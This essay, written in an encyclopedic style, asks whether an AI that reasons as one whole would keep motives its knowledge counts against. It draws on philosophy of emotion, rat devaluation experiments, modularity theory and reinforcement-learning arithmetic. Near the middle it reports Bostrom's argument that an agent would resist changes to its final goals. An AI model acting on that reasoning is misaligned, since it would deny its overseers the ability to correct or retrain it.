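# Whether Unified AI Reasoners Would Have Motives That Resist Known Facts

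## What recalcitrant motivation is and how it is tested

Recalcitrant motivation is a fear, desire or other motive that persists although the agent's own considered beliefs count against it. The standard example is fear of flying. A passenger who knows that airliners rarely crash and judges the flight safe may still be afraid from take-off to landing. Philosophers of emotion have debated such cases since the early 1980s because they challenge some theories of what an emotion is. At about the same time, experimental psychologists found a related phenomenon in rats that kept pressing a lever for food they would no longer eat. In artificial intelligence, some people expect a machine that reasons as a unified whole, without the divisions of a human mind, to give up any goal that its knowledge counts against. Others expect every learner trained by reward to have recalcitrant motives.

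The standard definition, for emotions, comes from the philosophers D'Arms and Jacobson (2003), in *The significance of recalcitrant emotion*: a recalcitrant emotion exists "despite the agent's making a judgment that is in tension with it". This is too broad unless the emotion must also persist. A post on the academic blog iCog describes a passenger whose fear flares up at take-off but fades once she realises that it clashes with her judgement, so it is not recalcitrant. Majeed (2018), in *‘Irrational emotions’ and their cognitive impenetrability*, makes the same point with someone at a salsa club who feels a stab of jealousy while watching a partner dance with a handsome stranger, despite knowing that swapping partners is the custom there. The jealousy is arguably irrational, but it is recalcitrant only if it continues in spite of the better judgement.

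Cognitivists hold that an emotion requires a matching judgement, so that to fear a dog is, at least in part, to believe it dangerous. *The Real Trouble With Recalcitrant Emotions*, by Grzankowski, sets out an objection that goes back to the philosopher Patricia Greenspan in 1981. Pat knows that Fido is a lovable and toothless dog, but she is afraid of him. If fear includes a belief in danger, Pat believes both that Fido is dangerous and that he is not, which makes a sensible person irrational. Most writers drop cognitivism at this point. Grzankowski thinks the cognitivist can still reply that Pat thinks of Fido in two different ways, one in the fear and another in the belief, and does not notice. But then people would have to be wrong implausibly often about what they are thinking. Both sides agree that Pat stays afraid despite what she knows. This could be because the knowledge never reaches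 whatever produces the fear, or because it does and fails to change it.

A recalcitrant motive can also be correct. Jones (2012), in *Response to Nancy Daukas*, treats emotions as a second system of evaluation that is at best partly integrated with reflective judgement. Jones sees an advantage in this, because feelings that always matched judgement could never correct it. "Recalcitrant" therefore describes how a motive relates to the agent's beliefs, without settling which is right about the world.

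Desires can be recalcitrant in the same sense. A man may crave his former employer's approval even though he thinks the employer is a fool. But it is less obvious what could count against a desire than what could count against most fears. To fear something is, in some sense, to take it as dangerous, so the fact that it is safe can show that the fear is a mistake. Someone who simply wants a thing may not be taking it as anything in particular.

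In the simplest case, a motive conflicts with a fact about means. A woman takes a tonic every morning because she thinks it prevents colds, learns that it does nothing, and still wants it. A motive can also conflict with a fact about how it arose. *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* (Benbaji 2013) describes Jane, who was bitten by a dog in childhood and cannot stop fearing dogs, including a puppy she knows to be harmless. The bite explains her fear, and nothing about the puppy does, which is a reason to distrust the fear. Facts about origin carry less weight against desires. Someone who learns that he loves the sea because his grandmother did has no new reason to think less of the sea. Finally, a motive can conflict with the agent's own judgement of what is good. A smoker may know every fact about cigarettes and think on reflection that the next one is not worth having, but want it just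 as much.

The difference between these conflicts matters most for final goals, which an agent values for themselves. An agent values an instrumental goal because it expects the goal to lead to something else it values. A traveller who wants a train ticket in order to reach a meeting has no use for the ticket once the meeting is cancelled. A final goal serves no further purpose, so this sort of news can't undercut it. An agent might therefore drop every instrumental goal as soon as it learned that the goal no longer served its purpose, and still never revise a final goal.

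### Two ways for a fact to miss

Psychologists call a process informationally encapsulated when it cannot use information held elsewhere in the same mind. A module is a specialised mental subsystem that has this property, among others. The philosopher Paul Griffiths explained irrational fears along these lines in the 1990s. On his account, certain emotional responses, including fear, can run on quick automatic mechanisms that beliefs barely influence. If such a mechanism classes a thing as dangerous but the person's beliefs do not, the person shows all the symptoms of fear while sincerely denying that there is anything to be afraid of. The iCog post revives this account, adds that the insulation comes in degrees, and proposes that an emotion is recalcitrant to the extent that it is insulated from belief. At the other extreme, a unified reasoner is an agent that can bring anything it knows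 to bear on every choice it makes.

The computer scientists' vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a three-armed maze. Under model-based control, the agent has learned where each turn leads and how good each place is, and it simulates the routes before moving and picks the best. Under model-free control, the agent has only a stored score for each turn, or a trained tendency to turn one way, and it acts on that without looking ahead. The score, called a cached value, is an estimate of how good an action is, built up from past rewards without a record of the outcome that made the action good.

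Caching is fast and takes little computation, but it adapts poorly when something changes. Suppose the food at the end of the left arm goes bad, and the agent learns this without walking there. If the agent uses a model, it can correct one entry, and its next simulation comes out differently. A cached score for turning left is just a number that doesn't record the food, so learning about the food doesn't change it. The score stays high until the agent has turned left and found the bad food. Scores further back along the route depend on that one, so they need fresh experience too. The agent's motivation is stubborn even without a wall between subsystems, because the learner never stored the link that would make the fact relevant.

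### Lever, pellet, illness

Around 1980 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised an experiment that distinguishes the two kinds of control. After training, the experimenter changes the value of an outcome and watches whether the animal's behaviour changes before it has experienced the action's new result. Psychologists usually call this outcome devaluation, but the broader name is revaluation test, since an outcome can also gain value.

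A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, without any lever pressing, the experimenters let it eat pellets and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so that it comes to reject the pellets. Control rats do not have the pellets paired with illness. Finally, all the rats return to the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers pellets. If it did, the rats could learn afresh that pressing brings something nauseating, and a drop in pressing would show only that they can learn from punishment. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing yields pellets and that pellets are now bad. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that a change in the outcome's value should directly alter the action only if the agent knows that the action produces the outcome and can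 evaluate the outcome in light of its current needs.

The early results, which Nelson (2006) reviews in detail in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, were mixed. In Adams's first attempt, in 1980, rats had one session in which every press produced a pellet and four half-hour sessions in which a press produced one about once a minute. Rats with the aversion pressed as much as the controls. When Adams later reintroduced the pellets, the same rats pressed less than the controls, so they had acquired the aversion even though it had not reduced their pressing earlier. The next year Adams and Dickinson trained rats more lightly, with 50 pellets at one per press and 50 more at an average of one per nine presses, and those rats did press less. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500, all at one pellet per press.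 After the illness treatment, the 100-pellet rats pressed significantly less than their controls, while the 500-pellet rats pressed about as much as theirs.

Psychologists describe the change as a shift from goal-directed action to habit. In reinforcement learning terms, a rat's behavior is under model-based control after light training and model-free control after heavy training.

Repetition is at most part of the cause. Adams had another set of rats make as many presses as the 500-pellet group while earning only 100 pellets. The illness treatment reduced their pressing if this training had taken two days, but not if it had taken ten. A further group ate hundreds of free pellets with the lever out of reach, and then earned as few pellets by pressing as a lightly trained group did. These rats also ignored the devaluation, so familiarity with the reward seems to be part of the cause. The reward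 schedule matters too. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues gave rats only two sessions of 30 pellets each, after some initial training. Rats whose rewards increased with the number of presses still responded to devaluation, but rats whose rewards depended on the time elapsed did not.

Other laboratories have found no habit after long training. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla taught rats two actions for one food and a third action for a different food, trained one of the first two far more than the other, and found both equally sensitive when the food lost its value. Dickinson explains this by proposing that variety keeps the link between acting and being fed noticeable. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, count many studies in which actions stayed goal-directed despite extensive training. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention,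 and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports the widest gap in how much training a habit takes. In some set-ups, about 360 pairings of press and pellet were enough to form a habit. In another, where rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, they were still pressing for the sake of the pellet after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pairings. Habit appeared in that set-up once the experimenters made sure that every tone brought at least one pellet. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing when its reward becomes predictable.

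Habits can also be reversed. Bouton reviews experiments in which an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings put an action back under the control of its goal, and concludes that habit learning inhibits the earlier knowledge without erasing it. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They trained 27 mice to press for a flavoured drink, with either two or seven days on the final schedule, and then let each mouse drink its fill of one flavour before the test. Mice with two days pressed less when they were full of the flavour they had worked for, while mice with seven days pressed just as much. When the researchers silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier work had tied to habit, the heavily trained mice became sensitive to the drink's value again. They evidently still had the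 relevant knowledge, but something about how the brain selected actions had kept it from affecting their behaviour.

Habits that resist devaluation are harder to demonstrate in people. In a 2009 study, volunteers trained for three days kept working for a snack after eating their fill of it, while volunteers trained for one day worked less. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times, using several designs, to produce habits in people by overtraining, and failed each time. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students for one day or three, then devalued a reward by making it cost them money. The length of training made no difference, and most students adjusted. Those who seemed to act from habit tended to be those for whom the devaluation had worked poorly, and the researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from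 two earlier studies. For any learner, behaviour that persists after devaluation is evidence of a stubborn motive only if the outcome has lost its value for that individual.

The test is also limited as a measure of recalcitrant motivation because it varies only what an outcome is worth. It doesn't test for conflict with a motive's origins or with a reflective judgement of the good, which nobody attributes to rats. A related procedure, omission training, varies the effect of the action instead. In a 1998 study by Dickinson and colleagues, pressing one of two levers delayed a delivery of sucrose. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to hold back, but rats that had earned 360 kept pressing. Because the rats experienced the delay while pressing, the continued pressing is as much a failure to learn from experience as a failure to use what they knew.

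It is also unclear whether a habit is a motive at all. The heavily trained rat would refuse the pellet if someone offered it one, so in one sense it does not want what it is working for, whereas the frightened passenger really is frightened. In both cases, though, part of the behaviour does not follow the facts while the rest does. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity of Distinct Actions to Reward Devaluation* reports an experiment in which, after long training, mice kept pressing the lever for a devalued food, while the same mice's licking and visits to the food tray still followed its value.

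### The argument in three premises

The case for expecting no such split in an artificial mind runs as follows.

1. Human motives resist known facts because separately trained subsystems of the mind do not receive those facts.
2. A unified AI would have no such subsystems.
3. Without them, new knowledge would reshape the agent's goals.

The animal evidence fits both the opening premise, that divided minds explain stubborn motives, and its main rival, caching. Silencing one region of a mouse's brain restores flexible behaviour, which suggests that a subsystem had been acting without the rest. But the model-free agent in the maze is just as stubborn, and it has only cached scores, with no subsystems. Two questions about people remain. The first is whether divided minds explain stubborn motives better than caching, which could occur in any learner trained by reward. The second is whether human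 fears and cravings are cut off from beliefs, or receive information from them but change slowly or not at all.

An AI built as one network could still have separate subsystems, depending on how training organises it internally.

The step from unity to revised goals needs both behavioural and philosophical support. The behavioural question is whether AI systems that can state a relevant fact drop the trained behaviour that the fact counts against. The philosophical question is whether a unified reasoner would revise its final goals, since even an agent whose every belief bore on every choice might use all its beliefs to pursue the final goals it already had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, implies that such an agent is possible. If it is, the three premises could show at most that a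 unified reasoner would stop taking the tonic. They would not settle whether it would ever stop wanting to be well.

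## The case that it comes from a divided human mind

No single author defends all three premises. The idea of an encapsulated module comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Griffiths applied it to emotions, and the psychologists Arne Öhman and Susan Mineka applied it to fear. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a theory of the brain in which a related division underlies every human motive, including desires. The best support for the premise that an AI would lack such divisions comes from Bostrom and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, though neither was writing about recalcitrant motives. None of these writers argues that an AI without the divisions would revise its final goals, and Bostrom gives a reason to doubt it.

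### Illusions that survive knowledge

Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, calls a reflex dumb in two ways. No reasoning comes between the stimulus and the response, and the person's beliefs and wishes make no difference to the response. A woman may be certain that an old friend would never hurt her, but she still blinks if he jabs a finger towards her eye quickly enough. By contrast, a chess move takes a lot of reasoning and depends on nearly everything the player believes and wants, including whether she is trying to win.

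Fodor argued that perception is like chess in that it takes inference, and like a reflex in that it uses only some of what the person knows. It takes inference because the light that reaches the eye fits many possible scenes, and the brain has to work out which one is there. His shortest argument that the inference uses only some of the person's knowledge is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Someone who measures the lines learns that they are equal but still sees one as longer, and even strongly wanting them to look equal doesn't help.

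Fodor concluded that perception runs on modules, which he compared to special-purpose computers, each with its own database. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes the nine features that Fodor thought typical of modules. A module deals with a narrow range of subject matter, operates whether or not the person wants it to, works fast and produces fairly general outputs. People can't observe its intermediate steps through introspection. It has a fixed place in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a typical schedule. The ninth feature, informational encapsulation, is more or less essential and helps explain some of the others, such as speed, since a process that consults less information can finish sooner.

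Fodor thought there was a good reason for this arrangement. Perception has to detect what is nearby right now, including predators, so missing a threat is worse than raising a false alarm. "Prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals," he wrote. Slower thinking can correct the mistakes afterwards. In his view, thinking is not modular at all, because good reasoning may need to draw on anything the person knows. On this account, each person already has something close to a unified reasoner, attached to perceptual systems whose outputs it can disbelieve but not change.

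Fodor limited *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) to cognitive processes, the only kind of psychology he claimed to know anything about, and did not extend his account to motives. Majeed (2022), in *Modularity and the Politics of Emotion Categorisation*, notes that Fodor did not discuss emotions specifically. Other writers extended the account by analogy: flying still feels dangerous to someone who has read the crash statistics, just as a line in an optical illusion still looks longer to someone who has measured it.

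### Fear as a module

Griffiths (1990), in *Modularity, and the psychoevolutionary theory of emotion*, developed the analogy into a theory of what he calls affect programs, a small set of reactions found in every culture that each coordinate facial expression, movement, hormones and heart rate. Aliffi (2014), in *Griffiths' psychoevolutionary theory of basic emotions*, lists the emotions as surprise, anger, fear, disgust, sadness and joy. Two systems can trigger these reactions. A hiker can frighten herself by thinking through what might go wrong on a climb, or she can glimpse a large animal and be afraid at once because an automatic appraisal mechanism has classed what she saw as a threat. The reactions are innate, but the mechanism learns most of its triggers. Aliffi points out that Griffiths therefore has to give the mechanism its own memory, separate from the person's beliefs, or it would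 not be encapsulated.

Griffiths argues that encapsulation best explains recalcitrant emotion, such as a fear of earthworms in someone who judges them harmless. It doesn't require contradictory beliefs like those cognitivists attributed to Pat about her toothless dog. But the strength of this argument depends on how much better encapsulation explains these emotions than its rivals do. One rival is caching, and Aliffi proposes another, in which beliefs cannot alter the appraisal while it is happening but can reshape it over time, as therapy appears to do.

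A later paper by Griffiths, *Towards a 'Machiavellian' Theory of Emotional Appraisal*, describes the mechanism's limits in more detail. Someone who finds a cockroach in her drink is disgusted even if she knows it has been completely sterilised, because her knowledge is stored where the disgust response cannot use it. She also can't inspect the process that produced the disgust. That process follows rules that favour survival over truth. For example, a hard poke in the back reliably triggers anger as if it implied an insult.

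Griffiths also claims that when an opponent grabs a footballer's shirt and makes him lose the ball, a single process in the footballer's brain both registers the offence and readies him to retaliate. Facts usually change what people do by changing a belief, which then combines with a separate desire. If Griffiths is right, this process contains no separate belief for a fact to change.

Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, narrowed the claim to fear. They proposed an evolved fear module that reacts automatically, and most readily to things that threatened our ancestors. Conscious thought has relatively little control over it, and it runs on its own circuit, centred on a small structure deep in the brain called the amygdala.

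The usual evidence for the first feature concerns snakes. According to Majeed, the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed in the early 1970s that people learn to fear snakes more easily than they learn to fear arbitrary things such as shapes, and lose that fear less easily. Mineka and colleagues found in 1984 that monkeys reared in a laboratory came to fear snakes just by watching other monkeys react to them. The fear was as strong three months later, according to In-Mind's *Origins of Common Fears*.

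For the second feature, Öhman and Soares (1994) showed people pictures of snakes, spiders, flowers and mushrooms too briefly for them to identify the pictures better than chance. Griffiths reports that people with a snake phobia still had a stronger skin response, a measure of sweating, to the snakes, and people with a spider phobia had a stronger response to the spiders.

This experiment doesn't test the third feature, because people who can't tell what they have seen have no belief about it that could calm them. A better test is to tell people something reassuring. In the 1970s Öhman and Kenneth Hugdahl trained volunteers to expect electric shocks after certain pictures, and then told some of them that the shocks were over. Those volunteers stopped reacting to the neutral pictures but kept reacting to pictures of snakes and spiders, though the news applied equally to both. This result comes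 closest to the evidence the first premise requires.

The case for the fourth feature relies on work by the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who traced a fast route that carries barely processed sensory information to the amygdala while the sensory areas of the cortex are still at work. Griffiths calls this solid confirmation that fear has more than one level of appraisal. But in LeDoux's scheme the amygdala also receives fully processed perceptions and input from memory, so the wider context can trigger fear too. The amygdala is therefore not sealed off from the rest of the brain, although an input that can start fear may not be able to stop it. Majeed adds that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts there is a dedicated fear circuit, because pooled brain studies have not revealed one.

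Even if all this holds, it explains only some recalcitrant motives. Griffiths says his theory applies directly to only a small part of what people call emotion. In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?* he contrasts the flash of anger at being poked in a nightclub queue with guilt over a failing marriage. The guilt can last through a long negotiation with the lawyers and influence which demands to concede. Majeed's example is someone who is angry with the president for years, gives money to the other side and boycotts businesses. Quick automatic reactions may be part of this, but they don't explain the plans, and they don't easily explain the man who craves his former employer's approval.

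The length of a flight also complicates the flying example. *From moods to modules* describes Ekman's view that a basic emotion lasts for seconds rather than minutes or hours. On that view, a passenger who is afraid from take-off to landing must either have the reaction set off repeatedly or be in some other state.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes's theory covers desires as well as fears. He divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch. *Two subsystems* (2026), a post in his series on brain-like AI, assigns more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume to a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are close to random early in life, but with experience it builds a model of the world and learns to plan. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, forms a steering subsystem that genes largely hardwire. It follows fixed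 rules, such as causing goosebumps in the cold, or producing hunger when the body is undernourished and rewarding the cortex for getting food.

On this view, these rewards shape what an animal comes to want. A person's cortex and a squirrel's learn in broadly similar ways, but the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts in the autumn. Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified.

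The steering subsystem has no direct access to the world model. A child's cortex will eventually contain some pattern of neurons that represents debt, or soy sauce, but which neurons depends on what the child learns, so the genes cannot wire a reaction to them in advance. Instead, the steering subsystem has its own simpler senses. A dark blob that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view often means a bird is coming, so the mouse's brainstem has a detector for such blobs, connected directly to a circuit for running away.

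But people have strong feelings about debts and reputations, so the two subsystems must be connected somehow. According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of predictors, which he calls thought assessors. Each takes input from the learned model and learns to forecast one particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps or crying. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of someone she admires feels shame because a predictor has learned to link that kind of situation with an innate reaction. Her steering subsystem receives only the forecasts and has no representation of "scientist" or "admiration".

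Under this theory, a known fact could fail to change a motive in two ways. Suppose a man stands on a glass floor at the top of a tower. His steering subsystem registers the drop through its own visual system and triggers alarm. His knowledge that the glass could hold a lorry is in the cortex and can affect the alarm only by changing the forecasts, which the steering subsystem may override, so the arrangement is close to encapsulation.

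In the other case, the predictor itself is out of date. After a dog bit Jane in childhood, a predictor learned to forecast alarm around dogs. Telling her that this puppy is harmless changes her thoughts about it, but the predictor's response to the new thought depends on what followed similar thoughts in the past. Retraining it may take many uneventful meetings with dogs. Such a predictor is more like a cached value than a module, so Byrnes's account supports the rival explanation of stubborn motives as well as the first premise.

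Byrnes also doesn't think that motives generally resist facts. In his account, just thinking about eating a sweet produces a forecast of sweetness. Someone who learns that the sweet is really soap will have a different thought and presumably a different forecast. Both theories divide the mind, but Byrnes places the amygdala in the part of the brain that learns, whereas Öhman and Mineka treat it as the centre of an evolved module.

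### Why an AI might lack the divisions

The simplest reason to expect AI to differ is that evolution did not build it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an artificial mind need not care about food, injury, predators, offspring or reputation. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Byrnes agrees that fear of spiders, disgust and loyalty would not appear in an AI by default. Developers would have to find out how these drives work and then choose to put them in. Bostrom mentions one exception, an AI copied in detail from a human brain, which might inherit the original's motives.

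Another reason is the way developers train large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. They start with one network and adjust all its weights together to reduce a single measure of error. No part begins with a private database or an innate list of threats, and if one part could do better by using information from another, training can strengthen the connection. By contrast, the mind's architecture fixes the boundaries of Fodor's modules more or less permanently. This seems to be the best argument for the second premise, though none of the authors discussed here makes it. But it concerns how a network starts out, and training could still produce separate parts. Developers also often build AI systems from several components.

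Third, language models can write out their reasoning before they act, so a relevant fact can appear in the text from which they work out their choice. In Fodor's terms, such an agent would do all its thinking with the unencapsulated part of the mind. *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995) argues that a robot will need facts about its own mental processes to do the tasks people give it. Such a robot could examine the source of one of its motives, which the woman with the cockroach in her drink cannot do. But this helps only if the reasoning that the system can observe determines its behaviour.

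McCarthy also argued against giving robots human-like emotions. He wanted robots to have many features of human consciousness, but he thought human emotional and motivational structure was probably much further from what designers would want, and he saw no need for it in a robot with human-level abilities. If he was right, an intelligent machine will not panic unless someone builds panic into it. The argument fits the robots McCarthy had in mind, which would represent facts about themselves in a logical language that people had designed. It is weaker for a system whose motives come from training, because training may produce tendencies that nobody intended.

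The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. In a footnote, Bostrom objects to the word "drive" because it suggests a felt pull that willpower can sometimes resist. He notes that most people have good reason to file a tax return, because it avoids trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one.

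For a passenger who is afraid of flying, the tug is the whole problem. An AI that wants electricity only for its work would be more like the taxpayer. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns more. This comes closer to the third premise than anything the other authors say, but it applies only to subgoals. In the same passage he argues that the agent would have a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. The footnote also describes an agent that already reasons well about means and ends, and gives no evidence that training produces one.

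### Where Byrnes parts company with the argument

Byrnes's theory explains the most human motives and is the hardest to fit into the second premise. He compares the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem to interlocking gears in one machine and warns against treating either as an agent. The steering subsystem does not understand the world and has no plans, and the learning subsystem cannot sustain a thought that the steering subsystem marks as bad. Byrnes rejects the reading that the learning subsystem is a rational self subject to primitive urges from the steering subsystem, which would imply that an AI could have the learning subsystem without the steering subsystem.

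Byrnes gives the example of a hunger striker who says that the wish to eat comes from the body and the wish for freedom comes from reason. He argues that both wishes ultimately come from innate drives, and that neither would remain without them. He makes the same point about MuZero, a program that Google DeepMind trained to play board games and video games. If its reward were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever and would not start fighting for justice. Removing the division would therefore leave an agent with no motives, but the argument needs an agent whose motives follow its knowledge.

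Byrnes also expects AI to have this division. He thinks developers will converge on a design much like the brain's, with a learner and a hard-coded source of reward. Some of its drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for general intelligence, but programmers could choose the rest, for instance a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He also sees the steering subsystem's separate senses as a useful design feature rather than an evolutionary accident. If he were making such an AI, he writes, he would "absolutely put in two sensory-processing systems", because a hardwired reaction needs a trigger whose location the designer knows in advance. An AI built this way might not fear snakes, but it could be just as unable as a human to influence the source of its rewards through what it knows.

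Asterisk notes that developers do not train large language models with the kind of learner and steering subsystem Byrnes describes, and that many AI researchers see no need to. If those researchers are right, his theory of the brain would be of little relevance to AI. It would still support the first premise, but it would give no reason to accept or reject the second.

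## The case that any learner trained by reward will have it

The rival explanation, caching, doesn't require a divided mind, so it would apply to an undivided network as well as to a brain. How strong the explanation is depends on how long an outdated value lasts and whether a capable agent would have reason to store values.

### The arithmetic of one lever

The simplest model-free learner keeps one number for each action and changes it after every attempt by this rule:

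Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

Here a is an action, such as pressing a lever, and Q(a) is its cached value, the learner's current estimate of how much reward the action brings. The arrow means "becomes". The reward just received is r, so r − Q(a) is the error in the estimate, positive if the result was better than expected and negative if it was worse. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the share of the error that the learner corrects. If α is 1, the learner expects the same reward as last time. If α is small, it averages over many attempts, which is safer if the rewards depend partly on luck.

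A model-based agent does a different sum:

value of a = Σ P(outcome given a) × U(outcome)

P(outcome given a) is the probability that the action leads to a particular outcome, U(outcome) is what that outcome is worth to the agent, and Σ means adding up the products over all possible outcomes. If a press brings food nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, and food is worth 1, then pressing is worth 0.9. The agent takes U as given, so a fact about what an action leads to can change the value of that action without changing what the agent ultimately values.

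Suppose that pressing a lever always brings food worth 1, and leaving it alone is worth 0.2. Then someone tells the agent that the food has gone bad and is now worth −1. The model-based agent multiplies the food's probability of 1 by its new value of −1, compares the result with 0.2, and never presses again.

The model-free agent stores two values, 1 for pressing and 0.2 for leaving. It stores nothing about the food itself, so the news that the food is bad changes neither value, and the agent presses. The reward is −1, so the error is −2. With α at 0.1, the value of pressing moves by a tenth of the error, to 0.8. Further presses lower it to 0.62, 0.46, 0.31 and 0.18. In general, the gap between the cached value and the true value starts at 2 and shrinks by a tenth with each press, so the cached value after n presses is −1 + 2(0.9)ⁿ. It first falls below 0.2 after the fifth press, so an agent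 that always takes the action with the highest value eats the bad food five times after the warning before it stops.

The delay depends on the learning rate. The agent stops after one press with α at 0.5 and after 51 with α at 0.01. The delay also depends on the test. If the experimenter withholds the food, as the psychologists did with their rats, each press brings 0 instead of −1, so the errors are smaller and the agent with α at 0.1 stops after 16 presses.

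The problem is worse because most rewards come at the end of a sequence of actions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) explains that the standard method, Q-learning, replaces r in the rule with r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Here max Q(s′, a′) is the highest cached value among the actions available in the next situation, s′, and the discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner therefore adjusts one estimate towards another before it sees how the sequence ends.

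Suppose the agent has to press the lever and then open a hatch to get the food, and has no alternative once it reaches the hatch. Both actions start with a cached value of 1, γ is 1 and α is still 0.1. The bad food lowers the value of opening the hatch, and the value of pressing falls only after that value has started to fall. The value of pressing now takes 14 rounds to drop below 0.2, instead of five.

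### Rehearsal

The rule also works on imagined presses. The computer scientist Richard Sutton used this in 1991 in a design called Dyna. A Dyna agent learns a model of the world from experience, then uses the model to generate imagined experience, which trains its cached values just as real experience does. If the agent in the example imagines pressing the lever five times, and its model supplies a reward of −1 each time, the cached value goes through the same numbers as before and ends at 0.18. After hearing the news, the agent could therefore learn to leave the lever alone without pressing it again.

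Rehearsal takes extra computation while the agent rests but none when it has to choose. In Jensen's simulations on a small grid, Dyna agents that did more updates after each real move made better use of limited experience, and their computation grew in proportion to the number of updates.

But rehearsal helps only if the agent first updates its model with the news. Jensen notes that a Dyna agent can rehearse from either an explicit model or a store of past experiences. Our agent's stored experiences all record the food as worth 1, so replaying them would push the cached value back up. Brains may do something similar. Jensen describes a prominent theory in which the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, replays experience to train the brain's model-free systems. In several navigation tasks, rodents' replay patterns are consistent with those that would be best for a Q-learning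 agent using Dyna.

### Why an agent would cache

If caching makes an agent eat bad food, it needs some compensating advantage, and one is speed. An agent that has ten options at every step and looks six steps ahead has a million sequences to consider, and each further step multiplies the number by ten. When Jensen compared the two kinds of agent on the grid, the model-based one learned a good route from less experience, but it took much longer to run, and the gap grew with the size of the grid.

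Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, add an argument from accuracy. They simulated an agent in which a model-based controller, which they call tree search, and a model-free cache learn side by side. Each controller tracks the uncertainty of its estimates, and for each action the agent uses the less uncertain estimate.

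Early in training this favours tree search, because each observation improves the model and immediately affects the value of every action the model covers. In a cache, information spreads back along a sequence only as the agent repeats the sequence, as with the lever and the hatch. But an agent with limited time and memory cannot follow every branch of a search, so Daw and colleagues add a little error for each step, which remains however much experience the agent has. The cache has almost no error of this kind, because it recalls a value instead of computing one. Daw and colleagues also assume that the task may change, so old observations gradually lose their relevance and neither controller ever becomes completely certain.

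In the simulated version of the rat experiment, the agent had to press a lever and then go to the food tray. After long training, the cache controlled the lever press, which was two steps from the food, while tree search still controlled going to the tray, which was one step away. When there were two actions for two different foods, the agent had less experience with each, and tree search kept control of both steps. The agent responded to devaluation wherever tree search was in control and ignored it wherever the cache was. This reproduces three findings from animal laboratories: heavy training makes lever pressing insensitive to devaluation, this doesn't happen when animals have a choice of actions and foods, and visits to the tray remain sensitive.

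On this theory, a stale habit is an occasional drawback of a sensible division of work. Daw and colleagues contrast this with a view in economics on which impulsive or emotional systems interfere with a rational one. In their model, both controllers pursue the same ends, and the cache is sometimes the better means to them. The brain they describe is divided, with the cache in the dorsolateral striatum and the search centred on the prefrontal cortex, but it is divided because exact calculation is intractable, a difficulty an AI would also face.

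How far a machine would face this trade-off between search and cached values depends on the machine. Cached values do better than search in the simulations because search accumulates errors, which Daw and colleagues built in by assumption. A computer that searched a small problem exactly would take longer but lose no accuracy. No computer can search everything on large problems, so reinforcement learning systems usually search part of the way and use cached values for the rest. An agent that looked three steps ahead would avoid a lever that led to bad food in two steps, but it could still choose one that led there in ten.

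### What the learner stores

Some learners store more than a cached value for each action, and some store less. This determines which news they can use.

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores how often the agent expects to visit each place if it keeps behaving as it does now, with sooner visits counting for more. The agent keeps a separate list of what each place is worth. To value a situation, it multiplies its expected visits to each place by that place's worth and adds up the results. This takes little computation because, as Carvalho and colleagues point out, the stored visits are already a compilation of the model of what leads to what, so the agent doesn't have to simulate anything.

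Suppose an agent at a junction gives turning left a weight of 0.9 for reaching a bakery and 0.1 for reaching a bench, while turning right always leads to the bench. The bakery is worth 1 and the bench 0.2, so left is worth 0.92 and right 0.2. If the agent hears that the bread is mouldy, which makes the bakery worth −1, it updates that one value. Left is now worth −0.88, so the agent immediately switches to turning right. Suppose instead it hears that the road to the bakery has closed and the left turn now leads to a swamp. Its stored weights for turning left are still 0.9 for the bakery and 0 for the swamp, so it still values left at 0.92. It turns left and has to learn about the change by ending up in the swamp.

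The woman with the useless tonic has the second kind of problem. A learner with a successor representation would quickly stop drinking the tonic if it no longer cared about colds, but would keep drinking it if the tonic did nothing.

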